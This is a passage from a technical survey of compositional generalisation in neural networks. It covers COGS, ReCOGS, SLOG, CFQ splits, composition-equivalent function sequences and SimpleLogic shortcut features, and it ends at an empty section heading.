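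Kim and Linzen (2020) point out in *COGS* that a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split may not correspond to any linguistic difference one could name. A model's failure on such a split shows that new arrangements cause trouble in general, but not which rule the model lacks. A compound in the test set may also have occurred a few times in training, so these splits don't strictly hold out combinations.

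*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) applies the method to questions that no generator wrote. These questions have no record of generation rules, so the paper takes the atoms and compounds from the structure of the correct answers. Every atom must occur at least once in training, and the algorithm swaps examples between the training and test sets as long as doing so raises the compound divergence.

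All these accuracies are now out of date. In 2021, *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* reported an average accuracy of 24.7% on CFQ for a modified Transformer, with about 48% on one split and 13% on each of the other two. None of these figures is an estimate for current language models, which are trained on far more text and code before they are tested on such a task.

### COGS and the format of the answer

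For COGS, Kim and Linzen chose to hold out named types of combinations. A grammar generates English sentences, and the model has to translate each into a logical form. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1), meaning that there is a cat and that it is the agent of a smiling event. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero.

COGS splits training from test mainly by grammatical role. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but is an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The single training set of 24,155 examples has 21 gaps of this general sort, and a separate grammar generates 1,000 test sentences for each.

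Eighteen of the gaps are *lexical*, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has not occurred before. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares this to filling in fixed templates. In the other three, which are *structural*, the structure of the whole sentence is new. In one, phrases such as "on the table" modify only objects in training but must modify a subject in testing, as in "The cake on the table burned." The other two nest phrases 3 to 12 levels deep after at most 2 levels in training.

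Kim and Linzen's networks got 96 to 99% right on new sentences from the training grammar. On the held-out combinations, a Transformer got 35%, an LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that reads in both directions 16%. Nearly all their correct answers were on the lexical cases. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) recounts how other researchers later raised Transformers' accuracy on the same data from 35% to 81% by changing how the model encodes positions and how long it trains. Accuracy on the structural cases stayed close to zero.

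Wu and colleagues suspected that the notation was causing errors. They deleted the "x" and the underscore before each number, which carry no meaning, and a Transformer's accuracy rose from 62 to 81% on one lexical gap, where a name seen only on its own in training must be used as an object. They suggest that the model had a strong bias towards writing "x" because "x" follows a comma 44,846 times in the original training answers, while even the most frequent name follows one only 4,279 times.

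Deeply nested sentences are long, so they need position numbers that never occur in training and that the model has had no chance to learn. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences into longer ones, which added high position numbers but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on the nested sentences then rose from almost zero to well above the best published results, so most of the earlier failure was due to sentence length and unfamiliar position numbers.

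The evidence on modified subjects is more mixed. In training, a phrase like "on the table" always comes late in the sentence and so has high position numbers. Moving some objects to the front and scattering "um" through a few sentences raised the Transformer's accuracy from 0 to 20.5%. Adding sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" raised it to 82.7% when the new phrases used the same label as the old ones in the logical form, but only to 24.7% when they had their own label. The added sentences also contain modified subjects, which are nearly what is being tested, so the jump to 82.7% is weak evidence that the notation caused the failures.

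ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, drops the redundant symbols, adds longer examples and replaces the position numbers with random ones. It accepts any answer that matches the correct one after a consistent renumbering. The networks now get some answers right on every gap, though on modified subjects the LSTM scores only 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Accuracy rose when Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers, so the old notation had apparently also helped models by letting them copy the order of the sentence.

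Wu and colleagues also doubt that the test of modified subjects is fair. Real languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner who has met "on the table" only after objects might reasonably conclude that it can only follow objects. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023), which extends COGS to 17 structural gaps, addresses this by adding 100 free-standing phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training set, plus 100 with relative clauses. It also separates depth from length by training on depths 0 to 2 and 4 and testing on depths 3 and 5 to 12. The table gives the percentage accuracies of two pretrained language models, T5 and LLaMA.

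| Nested structure | T5, depth 3 | T5, depth 5–12 | LLaMA, depth 3 | LLaMA, depth 5–12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the ball in the bottle on the table" | 93.1 | 16.6 | 98.9 | 20.6 |
| "Ava said that Emma liked that …" | 60.9 | 5.3 | 98.1 | 12.1 |
| "the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased" | 64.1 | 0.0 | 50.7 | 0.0 |

Neither model trained on depth 3 in this task, yet both did far better at that depth than at depths beyond 4. An unseen depth is evidently not the main obstacle when training includes both smaller and greater depths.

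Across all 17 gaps, the best Transformer in 2023 scored 40.6%, and AM-Parser, a system with hand-written rules for combining phrases, scored 70.8%. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, reached 67.3% with a small network that learns its combining rules. On questions with modified nouns, the network scored 41.4%. Wei sorted the 1,000 test sentences into ten grammatical patterns and found that the network got every sentence right in six patterns (414 sentences) and every sentence wrong in the other four (586). The 41.4% therefore depends on how often the test grammar produces each pattern.

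Wei attributes the failures to a lack of relative clauses and questions with "who" and "what" in SLOG's training set. Li and colleagues do include both, so that explanation needs revising, though the all-or-nothing pattern remains. A later system, in Wei's *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), reaches 90.7%. A pretrained language model, DeBERTa, reads the sentence, a small trained layer assigns each word a grammatical type, and fixed rules combine the types. Wei chose the types by hand, including four for relative clauses and questions. The result is good evidence that a network can supply the right types to a grammar, but it doesn't show that it can learn the grammar.

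### The cost of many splits

Researchers have to train a new model for each split to find out whether a result depends on the split, because the combinations held out in one split are training data in another. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) examine how much training this takes for pictures with labelled attributes. The usual procedure is to hold out some combinations of two attributes, such as shape and colour, train a model, and repeat this for each other pair. Six attributes make 15 pairs, so each architecture needs 15 training runs per random seed.

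Their alternative holds out combinations of every pair of attributes at once. With shape, size and colour, for example, one could remove all small cubes, all blue cubes and all small blue objects, then train once on what remains. This also makes the test harder, because a small blue cube now differs from every training picture in at least two of the three attributes. If only small blue cubes were missing, it would differ from a small blue ball in just one. Camposampiero and colleagues call the guaranteed minimum number of differences c and treat it as a setting of the test.

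They trained more than 5,000 models on six collections of images. When c was 0, so that test pictures could have values absent from training, no model generalised properly. When test combinations also occurred in training, nearly every model was perfect. In between, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the collections, most models struggled at c = 1 but were close to 100% accurate at the higher intermediate settings. Earlier papers used the name "compositional generalisation" for different values of c, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable.

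Accuracy averaged 11.6% lower on the single split than with separate pairs, at least partly because the single split removes 40% of the data from training instead of 10%. The architectures ranked in much the same order, so the single split seems adequate for comparing them. It doesn't show how much a score depends on which combinations are left out, because Camposampiero and colleagues kept the size and position of the omitted regions fixed. They also found that some pairs of attributes, such as shape and size, were consistently harder than others.

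### Controls

A model can fail on held-out combinations for reasons that have little to do with combining. One check is whether it is nearly perfect in distribution, including on inputs as long as the held-out ones. Kim and Linzen's Transformer was nearly perfect on the in-distribution test set overall, but it got only 13% right on the test sentences with answers longer than 95 symbols, while the LSTM got 68%. Deeply nested sentences also have long answers, so it is hard to tell whether the Transformer failed on them because of the nesting or the length.

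The model should also have mastered each component on its own, or at least in familiar combinations. COGS often includes only one training example of a word that it later tests in a new role. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of examples from 1 to 100, accuracy on the lexical gaps improved significantly for all three networks, so some of the original failures probably came from words that the networks had barely learned.

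Performance on held-out combinations also depends on whether the architecture can express the solution. Pruthi and colleagues chose simple string functions that Transformers can represent. AM-Parser, by contrast, scored exactly 0% on two of SLOG's gaps in all five runs. Wei traces this to combining rules that can't express those constructions, so more training data would not have changed the result.

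Random seeds set a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and they affect accuracy more on held-out combinations than in distribution. On COGS, accuracy on held-out combinations had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points between runs, while ordinary test accuracy barely varied. With a smaller language model in place of DeBERTa, Wei's later system averaged 18.8% on one kind of nested sentence over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 34.4 points. A few runs must have done well while most failed, so any single run would have been misleading. Wu and colleagues trained each of their models 20 times.

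A result from a single split is no more reliable than a result from a single seed. The three MCD splits of CFQ have almost the same compound divergence, yet the networks originally tested on them reached 29 to 37% accuracy on the first split and averaged less than 20% over all three.

Researchers should also report accuracy on held-out combinations separately, and preferably for each kind. T5 scored 97% on the 18 lexical gaps in COGS, but 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural ones. Its overall score was still 83% because most of the gaps are lexical.

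The held-out combinations should not be used to choose the model's settings. Keysers and colleagues recommend tuning on a random split, because tuning on data like the test set favors settings that suit the test's particular kind of novelty. The highest overall COGS score in Wu and colleagues' survey of earlier work, 88%, came from a model that its developers had tuned on samples of the held-out combinations in the test.

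## Unseen combinations that compute a familiar function

Direct models solve nearly all the unseen function sequences in some benchmarks and none in others, even when the sequences contain only two functions. Pruthi and colleagues found that where direct models succeeded, a different sequence in the training set usually computed the same function. They looked for the cause in the data because they had got both results from the same small Transformer. Some researchers have instead blamed the architecture, for example for having too few layers to carry out every step.

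### Composition equivalence

Three of the functions work on strings. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter (the first alphabetically if there is a tie), and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order. Applying filter, mode and sort in that order turns "banana" into "aaa", then "a", then "a". Applying mode, sort and filter gives "a" at every step, so both sequences end with the same answer. But on "bubble", the first sequence gives "ue", "e" and "e", while the second gives "b", "b" and an empty string.

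Two sequences F and F′ are *composition equivalent* over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. In other words, they compute the same end-to-end function on S. All the sequences equivalent to F form its equivalence class, $[F]_S$. For a training set A and a test set B, the degree of shared equivalence is the share of test sequences with at least one equivalent in training:

$$\delta_{equiv} = \frac{|\{F_B \in B : [F_B]_S = [F_A]_S \text{ for some } F_A \in A\}|}{|B|}.$$

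This is 1 when every test sequence is new but computes a function seen in training, and 0 when every test sequence also computes a new function.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) applies a similar idea to parts of an input, treating two fragments as equivalent if they consistently give the same output in the same context. It argues that a learner relying on pattern matching can reliably generalise only to inputs it can reach from training inputs by swapping equivalent fragments. The task there stays the same as the data vary, whereas in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues the task changes with each sequence.

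### Random bijections and string functions

Pruthi and colleagues built two data sets. The *uniform* one has six random bijections, which are lookup tables that replace each letter with another and never use the same replacement twice. Two different sequences of these tables almost never combine into the same table. Pruthi and colleagues compared every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings and found no duplicates.

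The functions in the *diverse* data set are filter, mode, sort, shift, concatenate and union. Shift moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet and turns z into a, concatenate joins two strings, and union joins them but drops repeated letters. Different combinations of these functions often give the same result. Sort and shift give the same result in either order unless the string contains a z, and union does the same as concatenate when no letter appears more than once across the two strings.

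A sequence uses each function at most once, so there are 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of six. Training used a random 80% of each set, or 24 and 576 sequences. The models had three layers and were trained on 100,000 examples, each with random strings of six different letters. Pruthi and colleagues trained direct and step-by-step models, with two ways of encoding positions, and averaged exact-match accuracy over five seeds.

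The step-by-step models got nearly every held-out sequence right in both data sets. The direct models got no held-out bijection sequences right at any length from two to six, although they had learned all the training sequences. They did much better on the string functions, especially with four to six functions. Models with 12 layers followed the same pattern, which counts against the idea that three layers were too few.

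Padding the sequences to seven places with an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, raised the direct models' accuracy on the bijections from zero to nearly 100%. But the identity can go anywhere in a sequence without changing the answer. Six bijections and one identity can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 sequences, which compute only 720 different functions, with seven sequences for each function.

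A random split scatters these versions across the training and test sets. The chance that none of a test sequence's six other versions is in the training set is about $0.2^6$, or 1 in 16,000, and on average 4.8 of them are. Pruthi and colleagues found that the model had to see four or five versions of a function before it could handle the rest, so this is about as many as it needs. Shorter sequences have even more duplicates. For example, two bijections in a fixed order can occupy seven places in 21 ways.

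Pruthi and colleagues think a similar problem explains why the direct models of Ramesh and colleagues scored well above zero on chains of five bijections. They name two likely causes, duplicates from identity padding and an average that included the training chains. The second is probably enough to explain the scores. Ramesh's team averaged over all 3,125 chains and scored each symbol separately, and a random guess from their ten symbols is right 10% of the time. A model that had memorised 2,000 training chains and guessed on the others would score about 68%, and their model trained on 2,000 chains scored 66%. With 1,000 training chains, the same calculation gives 39%, and the model scored 38%.

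Identity padding is very unlikely to have helped in that experiment, because each position had its own four functions and no chain had a padded duplicate. Ramesh and colleagues also ran a version in which all five positions shared the same four functions, so the 3,125 chains computed only 1,365 different functions. However, the models in that version wrote out their steps.

### From no shared functions to all of them

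For the string functions, Pruthi and colleagues had to find the equivalent sequences by experiment. They ran every sequence on 1,000 random inputs and linked any two whose outputs matched on at least 1% of the inputs. All sequences connected by these links, directly or through other sequences, formed one class. The 720 sequences of six functions formed 14 classes.

They first split the sequences about equally between training and test, keeping each class entirely on one side. To increase sharing without changing the size of the test set, they swapped about half the members of a test class with members of a training class. Accuracy rose from 0.4% with no sharing to 10% when half the test sequences had an equivalent in training, 45% when seven tenths did, and 78% when all did. Accuracy depended on sharing in the same way for Gemma-3-1B, a small pretrained language model they fine-tuned on the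 task.

A model can fail on a test sequence even when its training data included an equivalent one. At the halfway point, the model can have solved at most 20% of the test sequences with an equivalent in training, even if all its successes were among them. Pruthi and colleagues point out that some classes of equivalent sequences have only four to six members, which leaves too few for training, and that many equivalences hold for only some inputs.

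The low 1% threshold greatly affects the results. With strings of six different letters, mode always returns the alphabetically first letter. This letter is a vowel in about 35% of strings, and on all of those strings the filter–mode–sort and mode–sort–filter sequences agree. A 1% threshold therefore puts the two sequences in one class, while a 95% threshold would probably separate them. The table shows the direct model's accuracy for each threshold Pruthi and colleagues used to form the classes.

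| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At the 95% threshold, two sequences that agree on 90% of inputs can fall into different classes, one in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that copies the training sequence's answers will then get 90% right on a function that is counted as new. When the training and test sets share no classes, copying any single training sequence can't give an accuracy above the threshold. In the last four rows the model stays below the threshold, so copying could explain all its success. In the first row it exceeds the threshold by only three percentage points.

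Keeping whole classes out of training may also make the test harder by leaving the model with few examples of certain sequence endings. In one of the 14 classes, most sequences end with union or concatenate followed by shift, and in another, most end with union followed by concatenate. The zero on random bijections is stronger evidence, since a random split leaves no such gap.

### Positions and neighbours

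Pruthi and colleagues measure such gaps with two KL divergences. Let $T_j$ be the function in position j of a sequence of k functions, and let (T, T′) be two neighbouring functions anywhere in the sequence. Then

$$D_{pos} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P_{test}(T_j)\,\|\,\hat P_{train}(T_j)\big), \qquad D_{pair} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P_{test}(T,T')\,\|\,\hat P_{train}(T,T')\big),$$

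where $\hat P$ is the observed share of sequences or neighbouring pairs. $D_{pos}$ is large when functions turn up in positions where they were rare in training, and $D_{pair}$ when they have unusual neighbours.

Take the six sequences of two that one can form from filter, sort and shift. Train on the four that contain filter and test on the other two. In first position, filter has a share of ½ in training and sort and shift have ¼ each, while in the test sort and shift have ½ each. The divergence is

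$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The second position gives the same value, so $D_{pos}$ is 0.69. $D_{pair}$ is infinite because neither test pair occurs in training. It is infinite for any held-out sequence of two functions, so it is informative only for longer sequences.

The two measures can also give opposite results. Suppose the training set has filter–sort–shift, sort–shift–filter and shift–filter–sort, and the test set has the other three orders. Each function appears equally often in each position in both sets, so $D_{pos}$ is 0, but no neighbouring pair in the test set occurs in training.

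Pruthi and colleagues varied $D_{pos}$ by favouring half the functions in each position during training and the other half in the test. At the strongest setting, a favoured function was 220 times as likely to be drawn as an unfavoured one. Accuracy fell steadily as $D_{pos}$ rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster on the string functions, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that equivalent sequences encourage. On the bijections, step-by-step models that encoded absolute positions lost more accuracy than those that encoded the distance between symbols.

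As the bias grew, the number of distinct sequences in a sample of 360 also fell, from 360 to 50, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained other models on equally few distinct sequences drawn without bias. After this correction, the effect of position was smaller but still significant on the string functions, and it hardly changed on the bijections.

Unusual neighbours mattered less on the bijections, where accuracy held up until some pairs were missing from training. On the string functions, accuracy fell for both kinds of model as $D_{pair}$ grew.

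The measures also help explain results on sequences of different lengths. If a model trains on six functions and one identity, the identity fills each of the seven places one seventh of the time. In a test on three functions and four identities, it fills each place four sevenths of the time, which makes $D_{pos}$ about 0.50. Step-by-step models did well on lengths close to the training length and were less reliable on others.

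Direct models also did well on the string functions near the training length, because sequences of these functions can be equivalent even when their lengths differ. For example, filter and sort give the same answer as filter, sort and mode on any string with one vowel. The direct models failed on the bijections at every length except the training length. Moving an identity to another position doesn't change the number of bijections in a chain, so a chain of five bijections padded with identities has no equivalent among chains of six.

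Equivalences can also hide errors in step-by-step models. These models often wrote wrong intermediate results on the string functions but still reached the right answer, so a score based only on final answers would overstate how well they carried out the individual functions in the diverse data set. On the bijections, the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole chain of steps.

### Programs that solve the same problem

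Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of solutions to problems from coding websites. One of its tasks is to predict a program's output for a given input. Different solutions to a problem compute the same function, often by different steps. Pruthi and colleagues chose nine problems with six solutions each. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open language model from 2024, using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

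The experiment used three training sets of 100,000 examples each. One included four of the six solutions to each of the nine problems, another included four solutions to each of only five problems, and the third included none. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially with the number of problems included. With none included, the model did only slightly better than before fine-tuning. Replacing function names with random strings didn't change the pattern, so the model wasn't simply linking names to answers. There were exceptions, such as a function called minLength, where accuracy improved even without other solutions in training, possibly because the data contained a similar function under another name.

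This is weaker evidence than the experiments with short strings. Some of the solutions used different libraries and had little structure in common, and Pruthi and colleagues couldn't control the length of the programs or the order of their steps. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains. Two solutions to a problem also share an input format and a typical range of answers, and fine-tuning could teach a model these without teaching it the function. It is also uncertain what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Pruthi and colleagues assume that its pretraining did not include predicting the output of code, and they cite its accuracy before fine-tuning as support.

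### What should count as unseen

Pruthi and colleagues propose that a test sequence should count as unseen only if it computes a function that no training sequence computes. This stricter definition is needed because a random split of the 5,040 padded sequences holds out almost no new functions. Near-perfect accuracy on that split is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out a new function.

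However, whether a function is new depends on the inputs. If a generator drew the first string from a–m and the second from n–z, always without repeats, concatenate and union would be the same function. With strings from the whole alphabet, they agree on only about 17% of inputs. A finite sample also can't prove that two sequences compute the same function, since two that match on 1,000 random strings may still differ on up to 0.3% of all strings. The sample size mattered little here. With samples of 10 to 10,000 strings, accuracy was below 2% when no classes were shared and between 75% and 83% when all of them were.

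The threshold is a more serious problem. Under the literal definition, two functions are different if they disagree on a single input, so the 95% threshold is closer to it than the 1% threshold. But at 95%, direct models get 84% right on functions that count as new. They fail almost completely only if "new" means agreeing with every training function on less than 1% of inputs. It would be more informative to report, for each test sequence, both the model's accuracy and the highest agreement with any training sequence. Accuracy well above that agreement would be evidence that the model had done more than copy.

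The proposal also sets aside successes that may be genuine. A model that gets an unseen sequence right may have copied the answer from an equivalent one or applied the functions in turn, and it gets the same score either way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing*. In their task the symbol 3 means "subtract 2" and 4 means "subtract 8", so either order should turn x into x − 10. They trained models on a false answer, x − 6, for the order 3, 4 and held out the order 4, 3. On the held-out order, a model answers x − 6 if it copies from the reversed pair and x − 10 if it applies the functions in turn.

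Training produced both kinds of model, with small initial weights favouring the rule and larger ones favouring copying. For each answer, Zhang and colleagues reported the best of nine learning rates, so the experiment shows which solutions training can reach, not how often it reaches them. A later paper, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025), holds out both orders of a pair, so a model cannot copy the reversed one.

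Accuracy is also a poor guide to how pretrained models compute their answers. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) searched the layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for traces of the intermediate result f(x) while the model computed g(f(x)). The strength of these traces was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct (r² = 0.22 for the paper's measure of a step-by-step mechanism).

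Direct models don't always fail on new functions, either. Ramesh and colleagues paired each of 25 letter substitutions with each of 25 reorderings, and direct models trained on 250 of the 625 combinations could handle the rest. No two of the combinations compute the same function, so equivalence can't explain the result. Ramesh and colleagues suspect the models succeed partly because substitutions change which letters appear, while reorderings change only their positions.

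Models can generalize to unseen combinations even when the functions are random lookup tables. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* trains two-layer direct models on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of eight random permutations of 16 symbols. Without weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, accuracy on the other 19 pairs was 15%. With a suitable amount of weight decay, accuracy averaged 91% over three seeds, but too much reduced it to chance. Pruthi and colleagues used a single weight-decay setting, so their scores of zero may partly reflect how they trained the models.

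Copying the answers of one training pair would get only about one symbol in 16 right, so these models must have done something closer to combining the permutations. But the 1% rule would count none of the 19 pairs as unseen. Two random permutations of 16 symbols have about a 63% chance of agreeing on at least one symbol, which is 6% of the inputs, and these agreements are enough to link all 64 pairs into a single class.

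## Changed frequencies compared with inputs outside the support

A held-out combination lies outside the training support by design, but the missing support may not be why a model fails on it. If it were, a model would cope with new frequencies as long as the support stayed the same, and would do badly whenever a test left the support. However, Zhang and colleagues found that new frequencies alone can reduce a nearly perfect model to guessing in SimpleLogic, a family of logic puzzles from 2022. Voigt and colleagues tested both predictions on arithmetic programs in 2026.

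### Two samplers for the same puzzles

In a SimpleLogic puzzle, the statement being tested counts as true if it follows from the given facts and rules, and as false otherwise. A puzzle's depth, from 0 to 6, is the number of successive rule applications in the shortest proof. For a false statement, depth is how far one must search before every attempted proof fails.

Take six adjectives: angry, brave, calm, dull, eager and fair. The facts are "brave" and "calm", and there are three rules:

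- If angry and brave, then dull.
- If brave, then eager.
- If brave and calm, then fair.

The *Rule-Priority* sampler draws the facts and rules at random and then works out what follows by forward chaining. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here "eager" and "fair" become true. Nothing makes "angry" true, so the rule for "dull" never applies, and "angry" and "dull" are both false.

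The *Label-Priority* sampler starts from the answers. It marks brave, calm, eager and fair as true and the other two adjectives as false, then chooses facts and rules that fit. It arranges the adjectives in layers. The true adjectives in the bottom layer become the facts, and each adjective in a higher layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer directly below and have the same mark. The sampler then adds random rules but rejects any that would make a false adjective true, such as "if brave, then dull".

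Judging by the pseudo-code for Label-Priority, the two samplers don't have quite the same support. Suppose the last rule in the example were "if brave and eager, then fair". Label-Priority would need a rule for "fair" with all its conditions in one layer, but "brave" is a fact in the bottom layer and "eager" has to be higher up. Label-Priority, as published, therefore can't produce this puzzle, although Rule-Priority can. Rule-Priority can produce everything that Label-Priority does, apart from pointless rules like "if brave, then brave", so training on Rule-Priority puzzles and testing on Label-Priority ones is the cleaner test of a pure frequency shift.

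### A solution that BERT can express

Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a 12-layer pretrained language model that was widely used at the time. They first proved that a suitable set of weights exists by constructing one, then trained the model to answer true or false directly.

In the construction, the first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for an adjective and a number for its truth value, and always-true dummies fill the unused condition slots. In every later layer, each condition looks for conclusions with the same code and copies their truth value, which comes out between 0.8 and 1 for true and between 0 and 0.2 for false. The layer adds the three values to get a sum s and sets the conclusion to

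$$10\,\big[\max(0,\,s-2.3)-\max(0,\,s-2.4)\big].$$

If all three conditions are true, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any is false, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Each layer thus carries out one round of forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues built the 12-layer model and confirmed that it solves every puzzle up to depth 10.

So BERT's failures can't be due to a lack of capacity. But training may not find these weights, and may not preserve them even if it starts with them. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of SimpleLogic's creators. He started a Transformer with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, and found that ordinary training on examples of that problem could destroy the solution.

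### Accuracy by depth

Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 puzzles from each sampler, 80,000 for each depth, and divided them into training, validation and test sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
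| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-Priority, changed | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

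At depth 6, the accuracy of the model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles fell from 95.5% to 57.3% on a yes-or-no question, although the sampler that generated its training data could have produced the test puzzles.

The model trained on Label-Priority puzzles failed much earlier, at depth 2. Its later rise to 69.2% isn't a recovery, because false statements become more common with depth. About 35% of statements in the Rule-Priority data are false at depth 2 and 76% at depth 6, based on the answer breakdown in *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024). Always answering "true" at depth 2 and "false" at depth 6 would have been more accurate than the model at both depths.

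Training on both Rule-Priority and Label-Priority puzzles gave nearly perfect accuracy on both. Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on puzzles from a slightly changed Label-Priority sampler, in which statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy at depth 6 dropped to 55.2%. These puzzles were still within the support of the training data, half of which came from the Rule-Priority sampler, so a gap in support can't explain the drop.

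György and colleagues use a simpler problem to show how a learner can fail inside the support. The learner sees pairs of 50-bit numbers and must learn whether the left one is at least as large as the right one. The rule "larger than" gives the same answer unless the numbers are equal, which happens in about one random pair in 10¹⁵. No realistic training set would contain such a pair, so no learner could use the data to distinguish the two rules. Yet a test of equal pairs would be entirely inside the support, and a learner that had learned "larger than" would get every answer wrong.

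### The number of rules as a clue

SimpleLogic's training sets contained many deep puzzles, so BERT had more information to learn from than the learner in that example. Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT learned to use *statistical features*, properties of a puzzle that help predict the answer without reasoning.

The main example is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so statements tend to be true more often in puzzles with more rules. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of puzzles with 80. Label-Priority puzzles show the same tendency, but the pattern differs, so guesses based on the number of rules in one sampler's puzzles work less well on the other's.

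To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules as a clue to the answer, Zhang and colleagues drew a larger Rule-Priority sample and discarded puzzles until about half the answers were true at every number of rules up to 80. They kept each number of rules as common as before. At depth 6, the original model got 88.3% of the balanced puzzles right, down from 95.5% on the original puzzles. A model trained on balanced puzzles got 94.4% of them right, so difficulty accounts for less than half of the original model's errors.

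The model trained on balanced puzzles also did better on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 6, with 68.1% instead of 57.3%. That is still poor, so the number of rules can't have been the only shortcut. The number of facts is another clue. So is what Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor, which is the average number of adjectives in a fact or rule:

$$\frac{\#\text{facts} + \sum_{\text{rules}} \text{length of rule}}{\#\text{facts} + \#\text{rules}}.$$

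For the example with "brave" and "calm", this is (2 + 3 + 2 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 2. A higher value makes "true" less likely, because longer rules have more conditions to satisfy.

Zhang and colleagues hold that no one can remove all such features from the data. Some are too complicated for anyone to think of, and removing even the known ones soon requires many more puzzles. If a share p of the puzzles with some property are true, making half of them false without making the property rarer requires drawing at least 0.5/(1 − p) times as many puzzles. Of the puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so the multiple is about 5.5. Among those that also have a branching factor of about 2.7, the share is 97.5% and the multiple is 20. If they also have 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and the multiple is 55.6.

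These drawbacks arise because Zhang and colleagues balance the data by discarding puzzles. György and colleagues avoid them by drawing the facts and rules first and then choosing a true adjective as the statement half of the time. As long as a puzzle has both true and false adjectives, its facts and rules, including the number of each and the branching factor, then give almost no information about the answer. *To See the Unseen* (2026) chooses statements in the same way for puzzles with vocabularies of up to 9,600 symbols. Clues that involve the statement itself remain, such as how many rules have it as their conclusion, and the argument of Zhang and colleagues still applies to these.

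### Training on single steps

When Enström and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment, the model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles scored 50.0% on Label-Priority puzzles at depth 6. They also trained BART, a model of similar size that can write text, in two ways.

One version wrote out a whole proof before its answer, but its accuracy still fell when the sampler changed. After training on Label-Priority puzzles, it got 93.9% right on that sampler and 80.6% on Rule-Priority. The other version learned only to name the next rule to apply, or to answer "true" or "false" when the proof was finished. A conventional program added the rule's conclusion to the facts and gave the updated puzzle back to the model. This system scored above 99.8% for every pairing of training and test sampler. Some of its errors came from pretraining on ordinary text, such as writing "courageous" for "fearless".

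The conventional program did part of the reasoning, since it kept track of the facts and rejected rules that didn't apply. György and colleagues instead trained a Transformer on Rule-Priority puzzles to write out forward chaining itself and restate the full list of facts after each step. It got 100% on new Rule-Priority puzzles and 99.9% on Label-Priority ones, far better than the same model trained to answer directly. The change of sampler that had made BERT fail therefore barely affected this model's accuracy, although its puzzles had at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules and so were smaller than the hardest ones in SimpleLogic.

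Writing out steps doesn't always protect a model from changed frequencies. Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, study parity, where the model must say whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. With shifted distributions and corrupted training steps, models that wrote out their steps could do worse than models that answered directly. However, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a simplified Transformer that follows chains of links learns to take correct steps on any test distribution, if simple examples make up a large enough share of the training data.

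### Arithmetic programs in two spaces

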